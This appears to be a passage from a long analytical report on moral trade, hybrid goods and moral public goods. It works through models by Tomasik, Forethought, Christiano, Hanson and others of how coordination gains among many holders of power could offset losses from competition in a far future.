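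The same limit applies to every kind of trade between equal parties, because nobody can get more than the whole future used in their favourite way. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants paperclips, and so needs planets with iron and carbon, and another that wants simulations of flourishing minds, and so needs stars to power them. Suppose each gets 90% of its value from the resource it prefers and 10% from the other. With half of each resource, each faction gets 50% of the value it would get from having everything. If they trade so that one has all the planets and the other all the stars, each gets 90%, which is 1.8 times as much.

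A hybrid good would need at least 100 parties to multiply value by 100, and with exactly 100 it would have to be nearly ideal by all of their standards. Forethought doubts that such a good exists in most cases. With 1,000 parties, it would need to be only a tenth as good as each party's favourite, but it would have to be that good by 1,000 different standards.

How quickly h falls as N grows depends on how compatible the parties' values are. Tomasik suggests representing each party's values as an arrow in a space whose dimensions are things people might care about, such as happiness, knowledge or paperclips. Each party judges a change in the world by how far it moves in the direction of that party's arrow. Suppose the arrows are all at right angles, and together the parties can move the world one unit in any direction. A move along one party's arrow is worth 1 to that party and 0 to the others.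 By Pythagoras's theorem, a move that favours all parties equally is worth 1/√N to each, so the gain multiplier is √N.

| Equal parties | Highest possible gain (h = 1) | h if the arrows are at right angles | Gain in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |

The last two columns depend on the assumption that every direction is equally easy. Tomasik does not make this assumption, and nobody has tested it. If it holds, a hundredfold gain would take 10,000 parties. If instead every unit of value for one party took a full unit from the others, h would be 1/N, and no number of parties would produce a gain.

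If all the resources go into a hybrid good, a party that started with a fraction s of them multiplies its value by h/s, so a large party will refuse unless h is greater than its share. A small party may still have something valuable to offer. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maker with twice the power of a staple maker. If they simply divide the resources, two thirds go to paperclips and one third to staples, and neither does better than it would in a fight that destroyed nothing. If someone then invents a staple that can hold paperclips inside it, the staple maker can ask for more than a third of the resources in return for filling its staples with paperclips. If each unit of staples can hold half a unit of paperclips at no extra cost, the Nash solution gives staples half the resources. The staple maker's value rises from 0.33 to 0.5 and the paperclip maker's from 0.67 to 0.75.

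### How likely large gains are between linear views

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that linear views will often find good hybrids. If each view has a highly specific most efficient way to produce value, a single product is unlikely to be close to the best for both. People with different values agree on a lot today because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal, but better technology will let them pursue their final goals directly. A life designed for the most pleasure might become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any meaningful preferences, which would be a poor life to someone who thinks satisfying preferences is what matters. In the model, h is high while both sides want hospitals, and falls as each gets better at producing exactly what it wants.

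By the same reasoning, groups that now look united could split. Two people who both want to create as much happiness as possible might still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Each might then think the other's paradise wastes most of its resources.

This is partly why people with similar views may have less to trade, like the two who worship different gods and can do little better than split the resources.

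Parties can also have little to trade because their views already overlap. If each party gets a fraction v of its maximum from resources that others spend on their own favourites, the gain multiplier falls to hN/(1 + (N − 1)v). Tomasik describes a person who cares mostly about happiness and a little about knowledge and complexity, and would rate a future devoted entirely to happiness at 94% of the best possible. If two equal parties each rated the other's favourite future that highly, both would get 97% of their maximum without trade, and trade could add only about 3%. They have little to gain because they are already doing well, unlike the two worshippers, who may be unable to get more than half of their maximum.

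One reply to these doubts is that small concessions may require little sacrifice. In Forethought's example, the person who cares about pleasure could make their society freer while losing little pleasure, and the person who cares about freedom could do the reverse. On the curve that Tomasik uses for his ecologists and welfarists, the first point the ecologists give up gains the welfarists 10 points. People disagree about whether this would still be true in a society designed to be as good as possible on one view. If the ideal is delicate, even a small change could ruin it, and the first concession would do as much damage as the last. Both positions rest on judgement, since nobody has measured h for any real pair of moral views.

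Another reply is that linear parties can still swap different kinds of resources, as in the trade of planets for stars. Such swaps don't require a hybrid good, but they can't help parties who want exactly the same resources. Between two equal parties, they can at most double what each has.

Forethought itself suggests the most ambitious reply, which is to stop looking for goods that are nearly ideal on every view. A good with a very low h can still produce a large gain if N is much larger, so a very large number of parties might all do better by putting resources into something that each values only a little.

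## Models with many parties: paying together for goods that everyone values

Most people would like less poverty in distant countries, yet few give much of their income to reduce it. This need not be hypocrisy, since a gift costs the giver the whole sum but barely reduces total poverty. If a million people joined together and each gave that sum, each would see a million times as much relief for the price of their own gift.

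Poverty relief is a moral public good, meaning that many people value it for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. People benefit personally from ordinary public goods, such as street lights, but they may value a moral public good that they will never see or use. Forethought's other examples include protecting the environment, scientific inquiry, better treatment of animals and lowering the risk of human extinction. It acknowledges that the distinction between moral and ordinary public goods isn't sharp, since most people also have personal reasons for not wanting humanity to die out.

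Moral public goods are hybrid goods with a very low h and a very large number of parties to pay for them.

### From poor relief to a general argument

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that private charity may fall short because its benefits also go to people who did not give. The sight of poverty distressed him, and he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid for it. People might therefore be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did", but might give less without that assurance. Friedman thought public pressure could provide it in a small community, but that this would be harder in a large, impersonal one.

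Friedman accepted this as a reason for the government to set a floor under everyone's standard of living, and proposed a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. He saw no way to decide how high the floor should be except by how much tax the great majority were willing to impose on themselves. On this view taxpayers are buying something they want, so the tax resembles a trade. He worried that a majority might instead tax an unwilling minority for its own benefit, and he saw no protection against this except the electorate's self-restraint.

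*Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (Hochman and Rodgers, 1969) models a similar idea. Mutt earns $10,000, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is better off when Jeff's income rises. A transfer from Mutt to Jeff can then be a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. No one has to judge whether Jeff's need outweighs Mutt's loss, because Mutt has no net loss. With only two people, Mutt would probably just give Jeff the money. With many people like Mutt, each may prefer to free-ride, enjoying the result while the others pay. Hochman and Rodgers suggest that this temptation may be why governments exist.

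To calculate what taxes people would choose, they assumed that nobody could free-ride. In one example, five people earn from $1,000 to $5,000, and each gives every poorer person 5% of the gap between their incomes. The richest pays $500, the poorest receives $500, and the person in the middle breaks even. The tax rate on each extra $1,000 of income rises from 5% to 20%, so taxpayers who cared about the poor in this way would want a progressive tax.

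The model, in which the poorest families gain most, matched real taxes only loosely. In 1960 the richest American families did pay by far the most, but families earning under $2,000 gained only about $441 each from taxes and public spending, while those in the next bracket gained $1,110. Hochman and Rodgers wondered whether the poorest families had too little political power, received more private help, or only looked worse off because of how statisticians had allocated the benefits.

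Hochman and Rodgers also assumed that the size of the community made no difference, though its effect later became the main point. In their model, each person's tax is the sum of the transfers that person would choose to make to each poorer person, one pair at a time. Someone who would always rather keep a dollar than see one other person get it would therefore pay nothing.

According to Kuehn's *The Hardest of All the Problems* (2022), their colleague James Buchanan at first made an even more expansive case for redistribution, but by the mid-1970s he had largely rejected that approach in favour of narrower criteria.

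Robert Waldmann (2007), in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, pointed out that when many people pay, redistribution can benefit everyone even if each person gives a stranger's wellbeing only 0.00001 of the weight they give their own. Suppose a million rich people each pay $1 to the poor, and a dollar does a poor person ten times as much good as it does a payer. Each payer loses $1, counts the other payers' losses as about $10, and counts the gains of the poor as $100, so each comes out about $89 ahead.

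The name "moral public good" comes from Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods* (2020), which imagines a kingdom with 1,000 nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants together. Everyone's welfare is the logarithm of their income, so a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. But a noble cares only a millionth as much about any one peasant as about themselves, so giving a peasant a dollar is worth only one cent to the noble, and no noble gives anything. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, though, each loses one dollar and the peasants get $1,000, which each noble values at $10.

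The deal gets worse for the nobles as the tax rises, because they become poorer and the peasants richer. Their favourite rate is about 45%, which leaves the two classes with equal total incomes. Christiano notes that they would prefer a 90% tax to no tax, though only slightly with these numbers.

Christiano was arguing against the libertarian writer David Friedman, who claimed that if nearly everyone wants to feed a hungry man, someone kind will do it without help from politicians. Forethought notes the irony that David Friedman overlooked the problem, since he is Milton Friedman's son.

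### A million people, each with a galaxy

In February 2026 Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, writing for Forethought, applied the argument to a very rich future. They imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, an idiosyncratic good because nobody else cares about them, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Everyone has linear values and values the shared good only a thousandth as much as their own simulations.

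Without a deal, everyone chooses simulations of themselves. If everyone switches to the good they all value, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much per galaxy. Each is then a thousand times better off by their own standards.

The general formula is easy to derive. Suppose N people each have one unit of resources. Each values a unit of their own private good at 1 and a unit of the shared good at m, where m is less than 1. Acting alone, each buys the private good and gets 1. If all N switch, they produce N units of the shared good, which are worth N × m to each person. The gain multiplier is therefore

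g = N·m

This is the formula for a hybrid good, hN, with h equal to m. But a moral public good is easier to find, because it only has to be something that everyone already values a little. Forethought therefore expects moral public goods to produce larger gains than hybrid goods when there are many parties with linear values.

A gain of 1,000 would make up for a competitive loss of 99.9%, but the deal still gives each person only a thousandth of their maximum. Someone who controlled all million galaxies could get 1,000,000 by filling them with simulations of themselves. Anyone with a better than 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming sole ruler would therefore rather take that chance. Anyone who already owned more than 1,000 galaxies would also refuse, since they could get more than 1,000 by filling their own. The argument therefore works only if nobody holds a large share of the total, which is one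 reason Forethought favours distributing power widely.

The formula also shows where David Friedman's argument goes wrong. A person with linear values will pay for the shared good alone only if m is greater than 1, but will gain from paying jointly if m is greater than 1/N. With a million people, the second threshold is a millionth of the first. Everyone whose concern falls between the two wants the hungry man fed at joint expense but will not feed him alone.

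The obvious difficulty is free-riding. If everyone else switches and one person does not, that person gets 1 from their own galaxy and 999.999 from the others, or 1,000.999 in all, compared with 1,000 if they switch too. The difference is tiny compared with the gain from the deal, but each person does better by staying out, whatever the others do, so if everyone reasons this way, nobody switches. Forethought thinks taxation is the most promising solution and doubts that voluntary contracts would work well. It also considers cooperation between distant civilisations that never make contact.

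The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody values other people's private goods. If each person values a unit of anyone else's private good at v, the gain multiplier falls, as it does for other hybrid goods, to Nm/(1 + (N − 1)v). If v is a millionth, the gain in the galaxy example halves to about 500. If v is a ten-thousandth, a tenth of what people think the shared good is worth, the gain is only about 10. The gain can never be more than m/v, however many people join.

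A fairly high v is quite plausible. Someone who values civilisations of happy people would presumably see some value in a galaxy full of happy copies of a stranger. If they consider those copies half as good as the shared good, no number of parties could gain more than a factor of two.

Not everyone has to value the shared good. If only a tenth of the million people do, those 100,000 can make the same deal among themselves and each gain a factor of 100. We can only guess how small m might be. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be a few billion.

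### Ten billion people and three kinds of good

Forethought's other model adds ordinary needs. Each of 10 billion people has the utility function

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)G

Here x is what a person spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and G (distinct from the gain multiplier, g) is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The square root means that each extra dollar spent on basics is worth less than the one before. Each kind of good costs $1 a unit, and total wealth is $100 trillion, or $10,000 per person if shared equally. Forethought compares three cases.

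| Who decides | Basics | Self-simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single ruler who controls everything | $400 | $100 trillion minus $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion people who do not coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each of the first $400 a person spends on basics brings at least as much value as a dollar spent on simulations, which always brings 0.025. After that, simulations bring more. A dollar spent on the shared good brings the buyer only 0.000000000005, so the ruler and the uncoordinated people spend nothing on it. Once people coordinate, everyone else matches each extra dollar a person contributes, so that dollar buys $10 billion worth of the shared good. The person values this at 0.05, which is twice the value of a dollar spent on simulations and more than the value of a dollar spent on basics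 after the first $100. Each person therefore spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

Coordination raises spending on the shared good from nothing to 99% of the total, but the gain to each person is much more modest. Without coordination, each gets √400 + 0.025 × 9,600 = 20 + 240 = 260. With coordination, each gets √100 + (5 × 10⁻¹²) × 99 trillion = 10 + 495 = 505. That is about 1.9 times as much, which would make up for a competitive loss of a little under half.

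The gain is modest because N·m is only 2. There are 10 billion people, and each values the shared good one five-billionth as much as self-simulations. They buy the shared good whenever N·m is above 1, but how much they gain depends on how far above 1 it is. If there were 6 billion people, still with $10,000 each, they would put about 97% of their money into the shared good and gain only about 19%. With 4 billion, they would not fund it at all. A society could therefore redirect nearly all its spending to moral causes and still be only slightly better off by its members' own standards.

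For comparison, a 1-in-10-billion chance of being the single ruler is worth about 250 to each person if the losers get nothing. An uncoordinated share, at 260, is already slightly better because of the basics.

### When wants level off

Linear values make coordination look especially powerful. To see how far the conclusions depend on them, Forethought also considered other kinds of preferences.

Suppose a hundred people have one unit of resources each, and both private and shared goods have diminishing returns. Each person's utility is the square root of their private spending plus a tenth of the square root of everyone's total spending on the shared good. Under Forethought's equations for this kind of preference, people who do not coordinate put about 0.01 units of the total 100 into the shared good, a single ruler with the same preferences puts in about 1 unit, and people who coordinate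 put in 50.

The single ruler spends more than the uncoordinated hundred because one person's private wants are easier to satisfy than a hundred people's. Spreading power without any means of coordinating can therefore leave shared goods worse funded than under a dictator. In the example, coordination reverses this because it makes the shared good effectively a hundred times cheaper for each person. But the gain is again smaller than you would expect from the change in spending, since each person's utility rises by only 40%, from about 1.01 to 1.41. With linear values and an m of one tenth, a hundred people would have gained tenfold.

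A single ruler can even spend more on the shared good than a coordinated population would if private wants stop abruptly. Forethought's example is the utility function u = min(1, x) + kG, where x is private spending, G is spending on the shared good, and k is less than 1. Private spending is worth 1 per unit up to one unit and nothing after that. Suppose there are 100 people, 1,000 units of resources, and k is 0.005. A ruler spends 1 unit on private wants and 999 on the shared good. A hundred people who share power satisfy their private wants first, even if they can coordinate, because a unit of the shared good is worth only N·k = 0.5 to all of them together. That takes 100 units and leaves 900 for the shared good.

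Here the ruler funds more of the shared good, but everyone else is worse off. Under the ruler, each of them gets 0.005 × 999, or just under 5, because their private wants go unmet. When they share power, each gets 1 + 0.005 × 900 = 5.5. Even an equal chance of being the ruler would be worth only about 5. Forethought's comparison is about how much money goes to shared goods, which is the right measure for someone who cares only about those goods. The gain multiplier also includes private wants, so the two measures can give different answers about whether concentrated power is better, as they do in this example. If k were 0.02, the conflict would disappear, because the coordinated people would put everything into the shared good.

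A different problem arises if people spend a fixed share of their income on shared goods, whatever those goods cost. Someone might give 2% whether a dollar buys one unit of the shared good or 10 billion. Coordination then doesn't change how much people give, and neither does spreading power more widely. Forethought thinks people typically behave this way today, since those who learn that some charities are far more effective than they thought rarely give a much larger share of their income.

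One way to model this behaviour is to imagine that each person contains two negotiators, one who cares only about private goods and one who cares only about shared goods, who divide the person's budget by Nash bargaining. If they have equal weight and the same kind of utility function, they split the money in the same proportion however rich the person is. If the negotiator for shared goods has linear utility and the other has logarithmic utility, the share going to shared goods rises with wealth. So people who now give a small, fixed share might give a much larger share in a very rich future.

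Forethought adds that the shared good in this bargain is just the person's own spending on it, so what other people spend does not count. This matters because a donor who wants the world to contain less poverty gains from a deal in which everyone gives, while one who only wants to have done their own part gains nothing.

Christiano doubts that most people weigh their own welfare against a stranger's at any fixed rate. Someone who valued their own welfare more than 10 million times as much as a stranger's would have reason to donate to almost nothing. Someone who valued it any less would care more than a hundred times as much about everyone else together as about themselves, and would become radically more altruistic if they gained great power. Neither describes the ordinary person who gives a little. Christiano thinks giving is more like chipping in for a local park, which people do because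 they want the park and think they should do their bit. On that view, people already take part in an informal version of the deal, and m is not a fixed number.

### Smaller circles

People do not have to trade with everyone. Many care about groups smaller than all of humanity, and may do better by trading only with others who care about the same groups.

In an example from Forethought, a nationalist values a unit of resources spent on simulations of themselves at 1, a unit spent on their nation at 0.01, and a unit spent on a good that everyone in the world values at 0.0001. There are 10 billion people, and 1 billion of them are nationalists for the same nation. If those nationalists coordinate on the national good, each gets 1 billion × 0.01, which is 10 million times what they would get alone. If the whole world coordinates on the universal good, each gets 10 billion × 0.0001, which is only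 1 million times what they would get alone. The nationalists will therefore trade with each other and leave the universal good unfunded.

In general, people prefer the smaller group whenever its size times the value they put on its good is greater than the same product for the larger group. Here the larger group has ten times as many members, but its good is worth only a hundredth as much.

Suppose the whole world consists of ten such nations. They could not get the universal good funded by making a further deal with each other. If all ten switched from their national goods to the universal one, each person would get ten times as much of something worth a hundredth as much to them, which leaves them with a tenth of the value they had before. The wider deal would work only if people valued the universal good more than a tenth as much as the national one.

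Unlike the three factions in Tomasik's example, where two could join together and take the third's share, the nationalists take nothing from anyone. They only decline to join a larger deal, and each of them is enormously better off than without any trade. Someone who cares only about what all humanity shares would gain nothing, and might reasonably think that a world with weaker national feelings would be far better.

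### What people would be paying for

If N·m is large, the strength of people's moral concern hardly affects what they buy. In the galaxy example, people switch completely to the shared good whether they value it a tenth or a thousandth as much as their private good. Forethought concludes that how altruistic people are may matter less than what their shared goals turn out to be.

People may share no goal, in which case they have nothing to fund jointly. If their values converge completely, they fund the same things without needing a deal. The argument therefore applies only when values partly overlap. Today's agreement about all-purpose goods such as health and wealth is a poor guide to how much overlap will remain. However, Forethought points out that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different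 consequences for society. More knowledge could therefore reveal more common ground as well as remove some.

Shared goals may also be worthless or bad. People might agree to leave vast regions of space as nature preserves, which Forethought would consider of no value, or to punish wrongdoers excessively, which it would consider harmful. Forethought would rather these people failed to coordinate and spent the money on themselves, since private enjoyment is worth at least a little. A group with a shared goal may also be easier to threaten.

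Forethought does not expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. This argument addresses harmful goals better than worthless ones, because a large majority could spend a galaxy on something a minority finds pointless even if nobody's values were opposed. The minority would lose whatever value it had found in the majority's private spending, and if taxes paid for the project, it would also lose some of its own resources.

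If some moral view is correct, there is more hope, because many people might give at least a little weight to what is truly best, and the formula requires only a little. But they might give more weight to something close to it. For example, humans may care especially about minds like their own, and so agree to fill galaxies with happy humans even if other kinds of mind could get more joy, freedom or fulfilment from the same resources.

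## Models that set the gains against the losses

The million galaxy owners each gain a thousandfold, but nobody in that example attacks anyone else. Models usually include either trade or conflict, and Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) is one of the few attempts to include both. It estimates that about 10,000 to 1 million holders of power would give the best chance of a nearly ideal future after an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. This assumes that the holders of power differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen living people do.

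### Rare people who want distant galaxies

The first model has three types of people. Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings, and the model treats this as the correct goal. Rivals also want vast resources, but for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Nearly everyone is an easygoer, caring about the Milky Way and hardly at all about anything further away.

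Suppose an auction sells off space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours. Bodhisattvas and rivals buy everything beyond, which stays cheap. If the two groups are equally rich on average, their shares are proportional to their numbers, so with B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value.

Now suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. A single ruler picked at random has a 0.01% chance of being a bodhisattva, so the future has an expected value of 0.01%. Among 1,000 holders of power, the chance that at least one is a bodhisattva or a rival is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. The two types are equally common, so the expected value is half of that, about 9%. It rises to 43% with 10,000 holders of power and levels off at 50% by 100,000.

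Trade accounts for all of this rise. If everyone kept an equal share, bodhisattvas would own 1 part in 10,000 on average, whether one person held power or a billion did. With trade they end up with half, because 9,998 people in every 10,000 are willing to sell. For a bodhisattva that is a gain multiplier of 5,000, which would make up for a competitive loss of 99.98%.

The result depends on rivals being rare. If 1 person in 10 were a rival, the bodhisattvas' expected share would level off at about 0.1%, and Forethought accepts that a few bodhisattvas would then add little. Elsewhere, Forethought guesses that about 1 in 100 people with roughly linear preferences would be altruistic, which would give the altruists 1% of the distant galaxies.

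Nobody has measured how common bodhisattvas are, so Forethought multiplies three guesses. It guesses that 0.1% to 50% of people are committed strongly enough to doing the most good by their own lights, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect on their values in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of that group would have started from the right intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. Forethought finds it plausible that rivals are about as common, since they too must care about distant places and times. If every order of magnitude in such a range is equally likely, each tenfold increase in the number of people who hold power adds about as much value as the one before, up to somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million people.

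### Enough people to fund a shared good

If many people want distant galaxies for incompatible purposes, nobody can buy most of them cheaply. But these people can still fund a moral public good together if N·m is more than 1, where N is the number of people who hold power and m is the value they put on the shared good relative to their private one. Forethought guesses that m lies between a millionth and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, 1,000 power holders have an even chance of being enough, and a million would certainly be.

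Forethought doubts that m is much smaller than a millionth, partly because a preference that weak is hard to distinguish from no preference. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* treats a ratio of a few billion as somewhat plausible, and if that were right, a million people would be far too few.

Forethought's other reason for doubt is that people who care so little about what everyone shares could probably find a better deal in a smaller group. In its example, ten people from ten nations value national glory 80% as much as copies of themselves, and hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) 11% as much. Together they would fund hedonium, because 10 × 0.11 is 1.1. Forethought says that if there were twenty people, two from each nation, each pair would rather fund its own nation's glory.

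The arithmetic does not support this, because the national deal gives each person 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, while a deal among all twenty gives 20 × 0.11 = 2.2. A pair would do better by breaking away only if the other eighteen kept paying for hedonium, which would be free-riding. Extra people strengthen the smaller groups only if they are spread unevenly across nations. If five of the twenty came from one nation, they would get 5 × 0.8 = 4 from their national deal and would prefer it.

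Forethought also expects diversity to help apart from trade, because people who disagree may improve each other's thinking. A dictator surrounded by flatterers might never hear a good argument against his own values. Forethought thinks most of this benefit would come from having ten to a hundred people in power instead of one. Raising the number further, up to about 10,000, might also help by including someone who champions a rare view that contains an important insight.

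### One person who could ruin everything

The model represents losses with a fourth type, the destroyers. One destroyer might start a space race that wastes most of what it reaches, and another might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. If even one destroyer holds power, the model sets the value of the future at zero.

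The table shows the expected value of the future when bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000. The figures follow by arithmetic from Forethought's assumptions.

| Holders of power | No destroyers | Destroyers 1 in a million | Destroyers 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | almost 0 |

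The gains from adding holders of power level off once one of them is probably a bodhisattva, but the risk that one is a destroyer keeps growing. If destroyers are 1 in a million, the best number of holders is about 27,000. If they are 1 in 10,000, the best number is about 5,500, and the expected value of the future is only 19% of what is possible. Forethought's "wild guess" is that the rate of destroyers lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, so it puts the best number at about 10,000.

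The gain needed to break even rises quickly with the number of holders of power. If destroyers are 1 in a million, the chance that at least one of 10,000 holders is a destroyer is 1%, and trade has to multiply value by only 1.01 to make up for that risk. With a million holders, the chance is 63% and trade has to multiply value by 2.7.

Forethought gives this model less weight than the others because it doubts that one person could do so much damage. The most plausible way to do it would be in secret, after people had spread across space. Other holders of power could probably see the danger coming, and might refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. Without destroyers, the models favour numbers up to about a million, the top of Forethought's range.

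### How far to trust the range

Forethought warns that all these figures are very sensitive to the guesses behind them. The models assume that the correct morality is linear, and Forethought thinks the case for diversity would probably be stronger if it were not. The results also depend on whether large numbers of people will be able to make deals with each other. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the likelihood that people who seize it are worse than average. Taking all this into account, Forethought thinks the best number is probably higher than the one its models give.

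Forethought considers the assumption about how much people differ a major limitation, especially when few people hold power. A small group that seizes control together, such as staff from one AI company, would probably have similar backgrounds. A hundred of them might have no more variety in their values than a handful of strangers.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, is much more optimistic about rule by a few people. It argues that most people are basically good in good circumstances, and that the best possible circumstances are absolute security and a loyal superintelligence to consult. It predicts that rulers in this position would become better people over time, and puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1% to 10%.

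If that is right, trade can add less value. Suppose each of ten parties values a future ruled by one of the others at half of its own ideal, instead of at nothing. The gamble on becoming sole ruler is then worth 0.55 to each party, not 0.10. An equal division without trade or waste is also worth 0.55, since each party gets something from the other nine shares. Nobody can get more than 1, so trade can multiply value by at most 1.82 and make up for at most a 45% loss. The essay's optimism is hard to check, however, because no ruler has ever been that secure.

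### How much competition might destroy

In Forethought's model, competition destroys either everything or nothing, while in Hanson's 1998 model of space settlement the loss is more gradual. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, so it belongs to whoever gets there first. Selection eventually makes the frontier move at the highest speed anyone can sustain. At that speed, growth and death cancel out. A colony turns its wealth into seeds, the craft that found new colonies, and on average only one of them succeeds. Someone who wanted to use that wealth for anything other than expansion would consider nearly all of it wasted.

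Hanson does not estimate the total loss. The model predicts vast unused resources behind the frontier, because the few settlers who stay behind are in a hurry to catch up. Those resources count as lost if no one ever comes back for them. The break-even gain would be 100-fold if the race ruined 99% of everything for good, but twofold if half of everything were still there for later use.

In *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two kinds of loss from competition. The first comes from negative-sum contests, such as arms races, in which every party would prefer another available outcome. Since nobody wants these contests, Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help parties coordinate to avoid many of them. The second arises when some values have an inherent advantage. His example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources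 as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A utilitarian and a paperclip maker could agree not to do this, since neither would want to, but the locust enjoys it and has no reason to stop.

Fearon's bargaining model shows why trade fails here. In the earlier example, fighting is worth 0.42 to A and 0.28 to B, so a deal saves the 0.30 that the fight would destroy. Now suppose B is a locust that counts whatever the fight destroys as a success. Fighting is then worth 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58 to B. The two values add up to 1, so a deal creates no surplus to bargain over.

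Carlsmith puts no number on the loss, but one commenter on the talk suggested about 20%. The commenter thought it about 80% likely that space would favour defenders. Everything in space is far away and hard to attack, so whoever reached resources first could hold them easily. On that view, leaving the locusts alone would lose about 20% of the value of the future on average, and the break-even gain is 1.25. A counterargument in the same discussion was that the most efficient large structures might be too slow to dodge an attack, which would make them hard to defend.

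That 20% is an average over an 80% chance that nearly everything survives and a 20% chance that nearly everything is lost, leaving almost nothing for trade to multiply. If nearly everything survives and trade multiplies its value by 1.25, a party with linear values could regard that as full compensation for the risk. A party with satiable values could not, because it would already have had almost everything it wanted without the trade.

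In the same discussion, one commenter put the chance that someone in our universe could trigger vacuum decay at about 40%. Suppose this is independent of whether space favours defenders, and that if someone can trigger it, someone will. The chance of escaping both dangers is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, and the break-even gain is about 2.1. This estimate is pessimistic, since other parties would try to stop anyone who wanted to trigger it.

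### Which trades could cover which losses

The table compares trades from earlier in the report that get more value from what competition leaves. A gain multiplier of g makes up for the loss of up to a fraction 1 − 1/g of the original value.

| Trade | Gain multiplier | Largest loss it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal parties, perfect hybrid good | 2 | 50% |
| Ten equal parties, values at right angles | 3.16 | 68% |
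| Ten equal parties, perfect hybrid good | 10 | 90% |
| 10 billion people choosing among basics, self-simulations and a shared good | 1.94 | 48.5% |
| A million galaxy owners who value others' simulations at nothing | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| The same owners, valuing others' simulations at a ten-thousandth of their own | 10 | 90% |
| Bodhisattvas buying out easygoers, rivals equally rare | 5,000 | 99.98% |

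Every trade in the table would cover a 20% loss, but a perfect hybrid good is the best case for two equal parties. To cover that loss, they need a hybrid good that gives each of them at least 62.5% of their ideal. Tomasik's compromise between ecologists and welfarists gives 60%, which is slightly too little. No trade between two equal parties can make up for a 52% loss, since neither can more than double its value.

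More generally, N equal parties can make up for a loss of at most 1 − 1/N. The same limit applies to moral public goods, but it hardly matters because they can involve millions of people. The size of m limits them more. To cover a 90% loss, the galaxy owners need N·m to be at least 10, even if they see no value in each other's private projects.

A larger N raises the limit, but more parties do not necessarily make a better future. The gain multiplier compares a deal with what each party could do with its own share, which shrinks as N grows. This makes it useful for deciding whether to accept a share, but not for deciding how many parties there should be. Suppose 2,000 people divided the million galaxies, with 500 each. If they all put their galaxies toward the shared good, each would get a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much as their own simulations, which is as good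 as 1,000 galaxies of simulations. Each of a million owners would get the same, but their multiplier would be 1,000 instead of 2 because they started with only one galaxy each. More owners also raise the risk of ruin. If each owner has a one-in-a-million chance of being a destroyer, the risk is 0.2% with 2,000 owners and 63% with a million.

### Whether anyone would be left to trade

All these gains assume that willing traders will still have resources when they make the deal. But a party that spends everything on a shared good has nothing left for expansion, and in a long contest those who spend only on expansion may take the frontier. If competition cut the million willing galaxy owners to 1,000, each still owning one galaxy, N·m would fall from 1,000 to 1 and they would gain nothing from the deal.

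Carlsmith lists other ways that good values might lose. Some parties refuse to lie or steal. Others have fragile humans to protect, or spend resources on making sure their descendants keep their values. Parties that stop to think may also fall behind parties that don't.

The usual reply is the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that parties with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals and differ only in how they use what they win in the end. A utilitarian could fight exactly as a paperclip maker fights, then build happy minds instead of paperclips. In space, settlers could race as hard as the locusts and use resources for other things only once there was nothing left to reach. The race would eventually end because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of range. The long jumps discussed in *Space races* would also leave selection less time to change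 anyone's values. Copying rivals may let the traders survive, but it does much less to preserve resources, because the patient settlers have to burn almost as much as the locusts until the race is over.

Another reply is to make the deal before the race begins. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the mix of personalities on the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Waiting would make a deal harder to enforce. In an email exchange about the earlier model, Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, pointed out that anyone who slips ahead of the agreed pace becomes roughly exponentially harder to catch as their lead grows.

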